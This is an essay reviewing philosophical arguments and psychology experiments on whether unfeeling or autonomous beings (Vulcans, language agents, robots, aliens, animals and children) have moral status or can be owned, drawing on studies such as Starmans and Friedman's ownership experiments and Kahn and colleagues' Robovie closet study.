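*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a blog post prompted by a talk that Chalmers gave, separates the question of whether Vulcans matter from the question of whether anything in their lives is good or bad for them. The post leans towards the view that nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad in itself. But this could leave the Vulcan worse off than it would be if it could feel, so people would have strong moral reasons to give it that capacity if they could. On this view, a Vulcan can matter even if succeeding in its research does not benefit it. This kind of concern would seem odd to the Vulcan, which may well prefer a new laboratory to a capacity for joy.

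Some philosophers defend the requirement of feeling by asking why zombies do not matter. The obvious explanation is that a being without consciousness cannot feel pleasure or pain. But a Vulcan, though conscious, can't feel them either, so the explanation excludes both. Anyone who wants to include Vulcans and exclude zombies must find some other reason why consciousness matters. The Vulcan's goals can't be that reason, because a zombie scientist would pursue the same goals with the same persistence. One can conclude that neither matters, or accept that goals deserve some weight even when nobody is conscious of having them.

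### Machines that pursue goals

Whether an unconscious being can have a good of its own depends partly on what makes any life go well. Hedonists say it is pleasant experience, which rules out Vulcans, zombies and unfeeling machines. Desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Philosophers developed the desire theory with people in mind, but its basic formula does not mention feeling.

In a 2023 paper on AI wellbeing, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini applied such theories to existing AI systems. Their main candidates are language agents, programs that use a language model to record observations, set goals, make plans and act on them. They argue that on several leading theories of mind these agents have beliefs and desires, because the stored records guide behaviour much as a person's beliefs and desires do. They also argue that a being can have wellbeing without being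 conscious. They conclude that the chance that some AI systems have wellbeing is large enough to take seriously, though they do not claim to have proved that any do. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* cites their work to support the claim that some existing AI systems may already have moral standing if a "thin" kind of desire, one that does not depend on the capacity for consciousness, is enough for it.

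Frey's argument denies beliefs to cats because they have no sentences, but it can't exclude language agents on the same ground, because they store thousands of sentences and act on them. Frey could reply that storing a sentence is different from holding it true. He would then have to explain the difference, and an explanation based on how beliefs guide action would probably imply that cats have beliefs too.

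In *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022), François Kammerer argues that if materialism about the mind is true, felt experience is probably not especially significant morally, however special it seems from the inside. Ethics would then need another basis. The argument does not show that desire should be that basis, but it weakens the main reason for dismissing a being that wants things and feels nothing. It also depends on materialism, and many materialists will remain more certain that pain matters than of any theory that implies it doesn't.

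Singer, by contrast, requires sentience for moral status. *Contemporary Debates on the Status of Animals* (2005) explains that, on his view, coral reefs and giant sequoias lack moral status because they cannot suffer or enjoy anything. The same test excludes a machine that feels nothing, however elaborate its plans. Those who share this view can point out that a programmer can easily give a machine a goal. A chess program has the goal of winning, but nobody thinks its opponent wrongs it by winning. Outward signs of distress are no better as evidence. Comstock discusses Regan's example of a pinball machine that lights up "Tilt!" when someone plays too roughly. It would be a mistake to conclude that the machine is angry or in pain.

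Those who base protection on desire therefore need to explain what a language agent has that a chess program lacks. Feinberg requires belief, which would rule out the pinball machine but may not rule out the chess program, since it represents the board and works out what its moves will lead to. The Vulcan example doesn't settle the question, because the Vulcan is conscious. Someone can agree that killing a Vulcan scientist is wrong and still think that deleting an unconscious program wrongs nobody.

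### Blocked goals and public opinion

It is unclear how many people outside philosophy would share these intuitions. To test this directly, researchers could describe a being that feels nothing, vary whether someone blocks its goals, and ask participants whether the being was wronged. The experiments about monkeys, aliens and robots did not do this.

The closest case is the autonomous but unfeeling version of Pauketat and colleagues' imaginary assistant, Corion. In the largest experiment, this version led participants to give machines some extra moral consideration, which fits the idea that wants count for something without feeling. But participants may have inferred some feeling from Corion's independence. Every version of Corion also had to work overtime, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of blocking its goals.

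Surveys about robots tend to leave open whether having wants without feelings would earn protection. *Should Robots Have Standing* (Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh, 2022) summarises a survey by Martínez and Winter, in which only about a third of US participants were likely to support legal personhood and standing for sentient AI. Participants had to assume that the AI was sentient, so the results don't show what they thought about an AI that has goals but no feelings. The paper also describes a study by Banks, who found that people could imagine ways robots might benefit or suffer at human hands. A person who says that a robot would suffer if its owner abandoned it may mean that it would feel lonely, or only that it would never get to finish what it was doing.

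## Which capacities make a being seem impossible to own?

A parrot's keeper may believe her bird has feelings, memory and wants and still have no doubt that it belongs to her. Most of these capacities seem to have little bearing on ownership, but experiments suggest that people are less willing to say someone owns a being if it is autonomous, meaning it can decide for itself.

### Buying a man, an alien or a robot

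The main evidence comes from four experiments that the psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman published in 2016 and discussed again in *Why Children Believe They Are Owned* (2023). American adults read short stories in which somebody bought or made a human, an alien, a robot or a living, human-like creature. They then judged whether that person owned the being.

In some versions the being was autonomous. It could make its own decisions and choose whether to act on its desires or do as others told it, and people normally held it responsible for its actions. For all four kinds of being, participants were less likely to judge that someone owned the being when it was autonomous. Sophisticated intelligence, a wide range of emotions and the ability to use language made no difference. *Autonomy, the moral circle, and the limits of ownership* (Starmans, 2023) also lists reflection and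 self-awareness among the capacities that had no significant effect.

These results look very different from those on harm, where emotion had the most consistent influence on people's judgements. Similarly, many children and teenagers interviewed about a robot called Robovie thought it had feelings but could still be bought and sold. But the adult experiments varied the *range* of a being's emotions, not whether it could feel at all, and a man who feels only a few emotions can still be in pain. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would find it easier to own a being that feels nothing than one that suffers.

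Autonomy did not change how morally acceptable participants found it to pay for the being and keep it. They seem to have separated the question of whether someone owns a being from whether anyone should. For example, a participant could think it equally wrong to buy a man who can decide for himself and a man who cannot, but believe that the buyer would own only the second.

The moral result might have a simpler explanation for humans. If nearly everyone already condemns buying a man, describing him as autonomous can hardly make them condemn it more. This explanation is less convincing for robots, which people routinely buy.

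Participants were also less likely to judge that someone owned a being if the being was human, and this effect was separate from the effect of autonomy. Something other than a mind can therefore make a being seem impossible to own.

### Owning oneself

Starmans suggests that people see an autonomous being as its own owner. She connects this idea with John Locke, who argued in 1690 that every man has a property in his own person, to which nobody else has any right. If a man already owns himself, a stranger has no right to sell him, and anyone who pays the stranger does not become his owner.

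The fourth experiment of 2016 tested this idea. In the story, a man sells himself, his child or an unrelated man. Participants denied that the buyer owned the unrelated man but agreed that the buyer owned the man who had sold himself. Their judgements about the child fell in between. Self-ownership explains the difference between the two men, because only the man who sold himself was sold with his owner's consent. It might also explain the uncertainty about the child, if people are unsure whether a father has any ownership claim to his child.

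A simpler explanation doesn't involve self-ownership. Owners generally decide what happens to their property, and a fully autonomous being decides what happens to itself, so nobody else can be in charge of it. Starmans and Friedman also reason this way. But the man who sells himself is a problem for this explanation. He can presumably make decisions as well after the sale as before, so if that ability were enough to prevent ownership, the sale should have failed. Participants may have thought he gave up his freedom to decide as part of the bargain. Or they may have felt that he should keep his word, and saying that the buyer owned him was the closest available answer.

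The simpler explanation also implies that ownership is more absolute than people think it is. *Ownership for and against Control* (2025) reviews research in which children and adults accepted that others may sometimes use or even alter a thing without its owner's permission. People can also be seen as owning something they would rather not own. If owners often lack full control, a being with some independence should still be able to have an owner, as a cat that comes and goes as it likes seems to.

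Participants accepted a sale that Locke and Frederick Douglass, two well-known defenders of self-ownership, would have rejected. Locke denied that a man could enslave himself by agreement. Douglass held that every man is the rightful owner of his own body and can lose that ownership only by committing a crime. On either view, the buyer in the story acquires nothing, even if the seller is willing. Participants seem to have treated self-ownership more like ordinary ownership, which includes the power to sell.

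Another difficulty arises if people literally own their bodies as they own ordinary property. The owner of an apple tree also owns its apples, so a mother who owns her body would seem to own the child it produces. Philosophers call this the generation problem. Woollard (2016), in *I, Me, Mine*, answers that a person's title to her own body is conclusive, but her title to what her body produces is defeasible, meaning that a stronger claim can override it. The child's claim to its own body overrides the mother's claim to it.

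Similarly, an inventor who builds an autonomous robot would normally have a claim to it for having made it, but the robot's claim to itself might be stronger. Woollard's argument concerns persons, however, so it would apply to the robot only if the robot were a person. It also applies to newborns, if they are persons, although they can decide almost nothing for themselves. A philosopher can therefore defend self-ownership without basing it on autonomy, whereas Starmans does base it on autonomy.

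### What made the beings autonomous

The 2016 description of autonomy combined making decisions, being able to resist instructions and being responsible for one's actions. Any of these might have produced the effect, and they don't always occur together. A cat decides when to go out and ignores people who call it, but nobody seriously holds it responsible for killing a bird. Most people accept that cats have owners, so being able to decide and disobey may not be enough to prevent ownership. But people may have in mind a more demanding kind of decision than a cat makes, such as deciding whether a desire is worth acting on.

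Responsibility may also be important. In later experiments, Stonehouse and Friedman found that people more often judged that an artificial creature belonged to its inventor when it had done harm than when it had done good. They had predicted this because they thought people sometimes use ownership to express who is morally responsible. If so, people would have less reason to assign an owner to a being that can answer for its own actions. Researchers could test which part of the description matters by describing the same alien in eight ways, one for each combination of deciding, resisting and being responsible.

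Responsibility also differs from the other parts because it depends on how people treat the being. A reader told that others usually hold an alien responsible learns about its social position as well as its mind. The reader may infer that this society treats the alien as a member, and members of a society normally can't be sold.

The word "autonomy" has a similar problem. Starmans and Friedman introduce it as both the ability and the *right* to make decisions for oneself. If a being has the right to run its own life, then almost by definition nobody else owns it, so we would hardly need an experiment to show this. The ability is more interesting because someone could have it and still have an owner, as enslaved people did. The wording in the experiments was mostly about ability, but participants may have taken it to imply a right.

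People may also have inferred feelings from autonomy, as happened when Pauketat and colleagues described an AI system as autonomous and people gave machines more moral consideration. That inference seems less likely to explain the ownership results. If autonomous beings seemed impossible to own only because they seemed to have rich feelings, describing a being as having a wide range of emotions should also have affected whether people thought it could be owned.

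The experiments largely did not test intention and preference. A robot that fetches a cup on command acts intentionally but would presumably count as non-autonomous. Choosing whether to act on a desire requires having desires, but no experiment varied whether the being had desires while holding its power to choose constant. It is therefore unknown whether people would be reluctant to own a being that plainly wanted to leave but always obeyed.

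### Cages and fences

Children seem to apply a simpler version of the same idea to animals. Cognition Today's *Kids reason that Caged Animals are Owned but Free ones aren’t* summarises three experiments on children aged five to eight, which Julia Espinosa and Christina Starmans published in 2020. In the first, 94 children saw pictures of a man or woman in a back garden with a wild animal, such as a bear, a fox or an owl, that was either in a cage or standing free. Children of all ages were much more likely to say that the person owned the animal when it was caged.

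The children might have been relying on what they already knew about bears and owls, so in the second experiment, 100 children saw a green alien in an alien garden with an invented animal. Again, they thought the caged animals were much more likely to have an owner. Children might also have learned from films and circuses that caged animals belong to people, so the third experiment, with 81 children, replaced the cage with a tall fence. Some of the alien animals could jump or fly over it and others couldn't. Most children thought the animals that could escape were much less likely to have an owner than those that couldn't.

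The fence experiment shows that the children were not just responding to cages, but it is less clear that they were thinking about autonomy in the sense that mattered to adults. An animal that can fly over a fence is no better at making decisions than one that can't, and a bear doesn't lose its will when someone shuts it in a cage. The children may instead have been thinking about who physically controls the animal.

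Physical control cannot explain how most adults judge whether a person is owned. A prisoner can't leave his cell, but few would say that the prison owns him. If adults do infer ownership from cages and fences, they do so for animals and use some other rule for humans.

### Do parents own their children?

Starmans and Friedman noticed that the autonomy account has an odd consequence for young children, who make few of their own decisions and generally accept their parents' authority. If these children also believe that beings without autonomy can be owned, they should conclude that their parents own them.

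In the first experiment, 104 children aged four to seven met a puppet called Henry, who didn't know what people could own. The experimenter showed them pictures and asked whether anyone owned the animal or person shown. The pictures were of wild animals (a giraffe, an owl, a zebra and a deer), domestic animals (a cat, a dog, a goldfish and a hamster), and men, women, boys and girls. The experimenter avoided asking whether anyone "belongs to" somebody because a child might say that a boy belongs to his family without meaning that it owns him. A group of 101 American adults answered the same questions online. The table shows how often each group said that somebody owned the animal or person.

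| Being in the picture | Adults (%) | Children aged 4–7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic animal | 96 | 88 |
| Wild animal | 9 | 34 |
| Human child | 35 | 69 |
| Human adult | 11 | 48 |

Both groups were more likely to attribute ownership to the less autonomous beings, whether animal or human. However, the figures for animals are weak evidence for the autonomy account, because the question was whether anyone *does* own the animal, not whether anyone *can*. Most hamsters have owners and most wild owls do not, so a person who had never thought about autonomy could give the same answers from experience.

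The figures for humans are harder to explain in this way, because most adults deny that anyone owns a child, so children are unlikely to have picked up the idea from them. Several parents who were watching were surprised and told the experimenter they had never taught their child this. Overall, the children were no more likely to say somebody owns an animal than to say somebody owns a human. Adults' special treatment of humans seems to develop later.

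A second experiment asked 62 children about particular pairs of people. They said that a parent owns his or her child 86 per cent of the time, but that a teacher owns a pupil only 28 per cent of the time. They less often said that a child owns a parent (34 per cent) or that a pupil owns a teacher (10 per cent). Phrases such as "my daughter" therefore cannot fully explain their answers, since children also say "my mother" and "my teacher".

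The result for teachers is hard to explain by autonomy alone, because a pupil has little autonomy at school. Starmans and Friedman suggest that children expect a thing to have only one owner and know that their parents have the final say. But other rules of ownership could explain why children choose the parents. Preschoolers usually think that things belong to whoever made them, and know that parents make children. They also tend to think that people own what is on their land, and most children live in their parents' home.

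In a third experiment, 40 children heard about a boy who was either typical or unusually independent. The typical boy lived with his mother, who made decisions for him. The independent boy lived in his own house next door and made all his own decisions. Eighty-nine per cent of the children who heard about the typical boy said that his mother owned him, compared with 52 per cent of those who heard about the independent boy.

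This is the study's most direct test of autonomy, but it is small. The paper reports a probability of less than 0.001 that a gap this large would arise by chance, but recalculating from the percentages gives about 0.02. About half the children still said that the mother owned the independent boy, so his autonomy made them unsure but didn't convince them that nobody owned him. He also had his own house, so a child who thinks that people own what is in their home would have had less reason to say that his mother owned him, whoever made his decisions.

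It is also unclear what the children meant by "own". Children as young as three or four understand that owners can use their things, keep others from using them and give them away. Nobody asked these children whether the mother could give her son away. If they had said no, they might have been using "own" for another close tie that involves authority. Starmans and Friedman propose comparing what children think parents may do with their children with what they think owners may do with their pets.

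The adults said about a third of the time that somebody owned the child in the picture. Starmans and Friedman suspect that others may also think of children this way but avoid saying so because of the taboo on owning people. This is possible but hard to test with direct questions, because someone who denies it out of politeness gives the same answer as someone who means it.

Starmans offers another reason why adults deny that anyone owns babies or people with severe mental disabilities. She thinks modern adults, at least in Western societies, hold an overriding principle that people cannot be owned unless they choose to be, however little autonomy they have. On her view, owning a person is conceptually impossible as well as gravely wrong. The principle fits most of the results, but it means that autonomy explains less. A newborn would be impossible to own because it is human, and autonomy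 would matter mostly for aliens, robots and animals.

### Slavery and the moral circle

Any account of why people seem impossible to own has to explain why so many societies have bought and sold them. In *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (2023), the anthropologist Pascal Boyer traces ideas about ownership to how people compete for resources and cooperate over them. He argues that the abolition of slavery required no new idea of what ownership is. Defenders of slavery had portrayed enslaved people as essentially different from full human beings, and abolitionists widened the "moral circle", the set of beings whose treatment matters morally, to include them.

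Starmans replies that being inside the moral circle differs from being impossible to own. In studies that ask people how much moral standing they give to various beings, family and friends come first, followed by other people, animals and plants, with murderers at the bottom. Dogs, chimpanzees, chickens and bees therefore all rank above murderers. One poll found that about a third of British pet owners would choose to keep their pet over their partner. Yet people are comfortable with owning dogs and don't think that anyone can own a murderer.

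This is a strong objection if the moral circle is a matter of how much people care. Boyer could answer that he means something else, such as membership of a community whose members expect one another to deal fairly. *Ownership psychology, its antecedents and consequences*, his response to commentators, gives such cooperative expectations an important role in how people divide resources. A murderer has betrayed the community but is still a person it can put on trial, whereas a dog was never a party to its agreements, however much its owner loves it. On this reading, Starmans's examples are less of a problem for Boyer. But he would then need to explain what qualifies a being for membership, and the ability to make decisions and answer for them would be an obvious candidate.

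Starmans agrees with Boyer that abolition did not depend on a new concept of ownership. In her view, people changed their idea of those they enslaved, whom they came to recognise as having the same capacity for autonomy as anyone else. Some justifications of slavery fit this account. Aristotle claimed that some people were natural slaves, incapable of governing themselves, and plantation owners in the American South called the people they enslaved "unfit for freedom".

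Slaveholders probably knew that enslaved people could make their own decisions. Frederick Douglass and many others ran away, and an owner who sent men to catch a runaway knew that the runaway could decide to disobey. Slaveholders also punished people for disobedience, which makes little sense unless they thought those people could have chosen to obey. When they called enslaved people unfit for freedom, they may have meant that those people would decide badly or had no right to decide, not that they were unable to. Slaveholders also had a great deal of money at stake, so the claim may have been an excuse for owning people rather than their reason for believing they could own them.

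In some other societies, enslaved people could own property and even enslave others, which further weakens the connection between autonomy and being impossible to own. The anthropologist Igor Kopytoff suggested that the opposite of slavery in most societies was closer to citizenship than to autonomy, with the modern West a striking exception. Starmans and Friedman answer that a person whom others can force to work has very limited autonomy, whatever else he is allowed to do. That is true of his circumstances, but he may be as capable of running his own life as his owner is.

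## What do children say about a robot they believe has feelings?

Young children often say that a mother owns her son, so they might well also think that someone can own a robot. It is harder to guess what they would say about a robot that seems frightened. In *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children watched a robot plead with an adult, then answered questions about its mind, about harming it and about owning it. Because the same children answered all the questions, their views of harm and ownership can be compared directly. The adults in the experiments on Corion and on buying aliens judged only harm or only ownership.

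### Fifteen minutes with Robovie

Robovie is a wheeled humanoid robot with two arms and moving eyes, developed by a Japanese research institute. Ninety children, thirty each aged 9, 12 and 15, met it one at a time. Robovie shook the child's hand, pointed out an aquarium and disagreed with the experimenter about where the coral came from, until the experimenter gave in. It asked the child to move a ball in its way. Later it admired the child's "orange" shoes, which were another colour, and apologised for not seeing colours well. After a round of the guessing game I Spy, it asked for a hug, and 94 per cent of the children hugged it. More than half of the children had not corrected its mistake about the shoes. When the interviewer asked them why, 37 per cent said they had wanted to be polite or found the situation awkward.

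Hidden operators in a nearby room controlled Robovie's speech and movements, because the researchers wanted behaviour that only a future robot could produce on its own and wanted every child to have nearly the same session. Most of the children did not suspect this. Near the end of the interview, they were told about another child who thought that a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, and 81 per cent said that this child was wrong.

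In the next round of I Spy, the child gave the clues and Robovie guessed. A second experimenter came in, told Robovie that nobody needed it any more and ordered it into a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. The second experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and the game did not matter to it. Robovie replied that the game did matter to it and that the remark hurt its feelings. At the closet door, Robovie said it was scared because the closet was dark and it would be all by itself. The second experimenter led it inside by the arm. Hardly any children spoke during the argument, though more than half looked at the first experimenter. The first experimenter then interviewed each child for 50 minutes.

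### What the children believed and what they objected to

The table gives the percentage of children in each age group who gave each answer.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 | 79 |
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
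| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| It is not all right for aliens to sell Robovie | 70 | 73 | 47 | 63 |
| It is not all right for aliens to crush Robovie | 87 | 93 | 57 | 79 |

Almost all the children (98 per cent) said it would not be all right to put a person in the closet in similar circumstances, and none objected to putting a broom there. About half objected to putting Robovie there.

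Sixty per cent of the children clearly said that Robovie had feelings, but it had just told them that its feelings were hurt, so the figure is a poor guide to what children believe about robots in general. Even then, four in ten would not clearly say that it had feelings. Robovie's complaint about fairness persuaded more of them. Eighty-eight per cent agreed that stopping its turn was unfair, so at least 28 per cent must have agreed without clearly saying that it had feelings. When the children gave reasons for their answers about whether Robovie should have gone into the closet, 35 per cent mentioned fairness, compared with 10 per cent when the question was about a person, probably because they had picked up the argument from Robovie.

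Concern for Robovie did not always depend on seeing a mind in it. Kahn and colleagues sorted the children into four groups by how similar their answers were across the whole interview. One group, of eight children, scored high on the moral questions but moderate to low on the questions about Robovie's mind and about friendship with it. The group is small, but it is hard to explain if protection always results from attributing feelings.

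Most of the children who said that Robovie had feelings did not rule out that a person could own it. Sixty per cent said that it had feelings and only 14 per cent said that a person could not own it, so at least 46 per cent of all the children attributed feelings to it without ruling out an owner. Similarly, 42 per cent thought that Robovie should be paid if it taught people about coral all day, and at least two-thirds of those children did not rule out an owner.

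### Selling by people and selling by aliens

Near the end of the interview, the interviewer told the children a pretend story in which aliens come to Earth and find Robovie but no humans. The aliens shut Robovie in a warehouse for two years, then make it their maid. When they stop liking it, they sell it to other aliens on their home planet. Sixty-three per cent of the children said that selling it was not all right, although only 11 per cent had said that a person could not sell Robovie. So at least half of the children objected to the aliens' sale without denying that a person could sell it.

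The two answers are compatible because "can" is ambiguous. A child who thought selling Robovie would be cruel could still say that a person *can* sell it, whereas the question about the aliens was whether selling it was *all right*.

But the cases differed in more than their wording. The aliens had found Robovie and taken it without buying it, so a child might object to the sale for the same reason that it is wrong to sell a bicycle found in the street. The aliens had also locked Robovie up and put it to work, and 72 per cent of the children condemned each of these acts. Some children may have objected to the sale simply because they already disapproved of the aliens.

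The scoring also makes acceptance of ownership look more widespread than it may have been. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues' *Coding Manual for the "Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet Now!" Study* (2010) lists "in-between" (for example, the way parents "own" their child) and "I don't know" among the possible answers about owning and selling. Only a clear "no" counted towards the 14 and 11 per cent, so the other children did not all say yes. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless write that children thought Robovie could be bought and sold, and they describe the two questions as being about whether ownership and sale were permissible. The questions they asked support the narrower conclusion that few children think of a robot as something nobody can own. They don't show how many would find it acceptable to own one.

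### The robot dog and the price of a robot

The researchers had asked so many moral questions because earlier work on AIBO, Sony's robot dog, had given inconsistent results. According to Kahn and colleagues, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman analysed over 3,000 postings in online AIBO forums in 2003. Sixty per cent of members credited AIBO with mental states, but only 12 per cent of postings treated it as having moral standing. When Melson and colleagues interviewed children about AIBO and a live dog, however, 76 per cent granted AIBO moral standing and 86 per cent granted it to the dog. Part of the gap may arise because forum members chose their own topics, and an owner who would say yes if asked whether AIBO has rights might never think to post about them.

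Two of the five moral questions that Melson and colleagues asked were whether it was OK to throw AIBO in the garbage and whether it was OK to destroy it. A child could say no to both without thinking that either act would wrong AIBO. The child might object because AIBO is expensive, and would say the same about a computer. Shen (2015), in *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, adds that some children may have been thinking of how angry their parents would be.

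Watching children play avoids some of the difficulty with asking them questions. In a 2006 study that Shen reviews, 80 preschool children said much the same things about AIBO as about a stuffed dog, including that it was not OK to hit it. But they tried to get AIBO to respond 683 times and the stuffed dog only 180 times, so they evidently expected more of AIBO. They were also rough with the stuffed dog 184 times and with AIBO only 39 times. Their gentleness with AIBO is harder to interpret, since children also learn to be careful with hard, expensive machines.

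Kahn and colleagues adopted a stricter test for the Robovie study. To pass it, a child had to say that putting Robovie in the closet was not all right and that it would still be wrong in a faraway country where people did it all the time. The child also had to give a moral reason, such as unfairness or harm to Robovie. Under this test, the proportion counted as objecting fell from 54 to 31 per cent for Robovie and from 98 to 74 per cent for a person shut in the closet, so the test evidently misses some genuine moral objections.

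The alien story dealt with the problem differently, by removing everyone who might lose money or get angry. Seventy-nine per cent still said it was not all right to crush Robovie for recycling. A few may have thought it a waste of a good robot, but no human owner would have been harmed.

### A robot hit on the head

No robot at the time could come close to Robovie's conversation without human help. Shen therefore used RoboMe, a toy about 12 inches high with an iPhone for a face, which ran on its own software and often failed to understand what people said to it. Half of the 120 participants were aged 8 or 9, and half were 14 or 15. Half of each age group met the robot, which the experimenter introduced as Momo. The other half met the same talking face on an iPhone on a stand.

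Momo told the children about its hobbies, danced and made a fart joke. Then a second adult came in to fetch a book and asked Momo how it was. Momo answered a different question, about its age. The adult tried four more times, said "This is frustrating!" and hit Momo on the head with the book. Momo looked dazed and said that some of its memory was corrupted.

Shen asked children whether it was all right to hit, to own and sell, and to experiment on a human, a pet, the robot Momo and a basic phone that could only call and text. The table shows what percentage of the children who met the robot objected, with ages 8–9 before the slash and ages 14–15 after it. The figures for hitting include only children who passed a version of the strict test.

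| Objected to | Robot | Pet | Human | Basic phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting it | 93 / 43 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 97 | 3 / 0 |
| Owning and selling it | 7 / 0 | 3 / 7 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Experimenting on it | 55 / 3 | 90 / 67 | 100 / 100 | 10 / 0 |

Seventy per cent of the younger children and 47 per cent of the older ones said that it was not all right to hit the basic phone, but only one child gave a reason about the phone itself. Without the strict test, Shen might have concluded that many children think people can wrong a phone.

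The older children were also more likely to explain their objection in terms of "artificial emotion". One child said that Momo "has feelings like programmed into it" and that being mean to it would still make it sad. Shen counted this as a moral reason, along with saying that Momo had emotions. The traditional list of reasons leaves both out, and on that list the figures for hitting the robot fall from 93 to 77 per cent among the younger children and from 43 to 30 per cent among the older ones. That is still 32 of the 60 children, a larger share than the 31 per cent who passed the strict test for Robovie, even though Momo was a much less impressive robot. The most likely explanation is that hitting a robot on the head is more serious than putting it in a closet.

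When Shen asked whether owning and selling Momo was "all right", with no theft or pretend story, almost nobody objected. If the moral wording were enough to make children object to selling a robot, more of them should have objected here. The aliens' earlier behaviour therefore seems a better explanation than the wording. The comparison isn't decisive, because Momo was a cheap toy from a shop and had never begged anyone for anything. A researcher could settle the matter by asking whether it would be all right for someone who had paid for Robovie to sell it.

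### Something between living and non-living

Fourteen per cent of the children who met Robovie said that it was a living being and 48 per cent said that it was not. The other 38 per cent would not choose. One described it as "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues suggest, while calling the idea highly speculative, that such robots may form a new category of being. They compare asking whether a robot is alive to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. The question is understandable, but neither answer is right.

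Shen tested a more detailed version of this idea. If robots form a category of their own, children should give them a combination of protections they give nothing else. The 14- and 15-year-olds treated the robot much like the basic phone, except that far more of them thought it was wrong to hit the robot. The 8- and 9-year-olds treated the robot much like a pet, and their answers about the robot and the pet differed significantly on only one of Shen's five measures. If these younger children thought of the robot as a kind of pet, a new category isn't needed to explain their answers. However, with only 30 children in each group, the study could have missed real differences.

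The averages can also mislead. Fifty-four per cent of children objected to putting Robovie in the closet, compared with none for a broom and 98 per cent for a person. About a third of the children scored high on all of Kahn and colleagues' scales, and more than a quarter scored moderate to low on all of them. A mixture of children who see Robovie as someone and children who see it as something would produce an average in the middle even if no child had a new category in mind. The 38 per cent who refused to call Robovie living or non-living are better evidence of a new category, because each of them gave an in-between answer, though a child who is merely unsure might also say "half living".

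### Belief in robot feeling falls with age

The 15-year-olds credited Robovie with less than the younger children did, and were much more divided. Fourteen of the 30 were in the group with moderate to low scores on everything. The 9- and 12-year-olds did not differ significantly.

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025), examined younger children's views in more detail. In their first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy called Matt who pushed Drew over and called him a mean name. Drew was another boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear, depending on which story the child heard. The children said whether Drew was hurt, whether Matt should get in trouble, and, as separate measures, what Drew could feel (experience) and do (agency). In the second experiment, 156 American adults answered the same questions. The table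 gives average ratings from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

| Rating of Drew | Children: boy | Children: robot | Children: bear | Adults: boy | Adults: robot | Adults: bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (such as memory and planning) | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience (such as fear and hunger) | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Was hurt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

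The adults thought the robot had a fair amount of agency but almost no experience, and that it was hurt no more than the bear was. The children rated the robot's agency about as highly as the boy's. They thought the robot had a good deal of experience and was hurt nearly as much as the boy, and that Matt deserved about as much punishment for hurting the robot as for hurting the boy.

To find the age at which this changes, the third experiment had 148 children aged 5 to 10 each judge all three versions of Drew and say whether it was "okay" for Matt to do what he did. Older children credited the robot with less of both kinds of capacity relative to the boy, and the drop with age was steeper for experience. They were also more tolerant of what Matt did to the robot.

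Experience predicted disapproval better than agency did. The regression coefficients, which measure how much disapproval rose as the ratings rose, were 0.24 for experience (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.32) and 0.13 for agency (0.05 to 0.20). The intervals overlap slightly, so the difference between the coefficients is less certain than either result. The analysis pooled the boy, the robot and the bear, so part of the link may only reflect differences between the characters, as in Gray and colleagues' survey.

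The questions about agency were also unusual. To keep the session short, Reinecke and colleagues asked only about self-control and telling right from wrong. Weisman and colleagues' participants had grouped these abilities with guilt and pride rather than with memory. A child who thought a robot could remember and plan, but had no conscience, would therefore have given it a low agency score.

In the fourth experiment, another 151 children aged 5 to 10 received four tokens for each of four partners (the boy, the robot, the bear and a rock). They could give some to that partner or keep them to exchange for a prize. On average, they gave the robot about as much as the boy, though older children gave it relatively less. This time experience and agency predicted giving about equally well, with coefficients of 0.12 and 0.11. Feeling may therefore matter more when children judge an injury than when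 they decide whom to share with. Theriault and Young noticed a similar pattern in adults, whose wish to make a character happy was associated with agency as well as experience.

These studies compared children of different ages at about the same time rather than following the same children as they grew up. The teenagers may have outgrown an earlier belief that robots have feelings, or they may never have held it because robots and talking devices were rarer when they were small. Shen reports that the psychologist Rachel Severson suggests children who grow up with such robots may keep their view of them into adulthood. Shen found no sign that children's experience with smartphones, robots or computers affected whether they thought it wrong to hit Momo, but living with a sociable robot for years might still have an effect.

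### Were the children pretending?

The young children gave the toy bear 2.04 out of 3 for being hurt, though few children who play with toy bears are likely to believe that a push really hurts one. They may have been answering within the story, as they would if someone asked whether the wolf in a fairy tale was hungry. If so, they may also have been pretending when they answered about the robot.

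Reinecke and colleagues introduced the tokens partly to test this. A child who was only pretending that a rock mattered should not have given up part of a prize for it, yet some children did. This could mean that they believed the rock mattered, or that they kept pretending even though they lost a little by it. They may also have wanted to look generous in front of the experimenter.

The children who met Robovie were older, and their robot was in the room with them. Kahn and colleagues discuss an objection from Herbert Clark, who compares robots to characters in a play. Audiences become involved in King Lear's troubles, but they don't walk up to the actor and give him advice. The researchers reply that the children kept to their views throughout a long interview that sometimes challenged those views, and that the children's behavior in the session matched what they said afterwards. But a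 child could also behave consistently out of politeness, and an audience can stay involved in Lear's troubles for the whole play.

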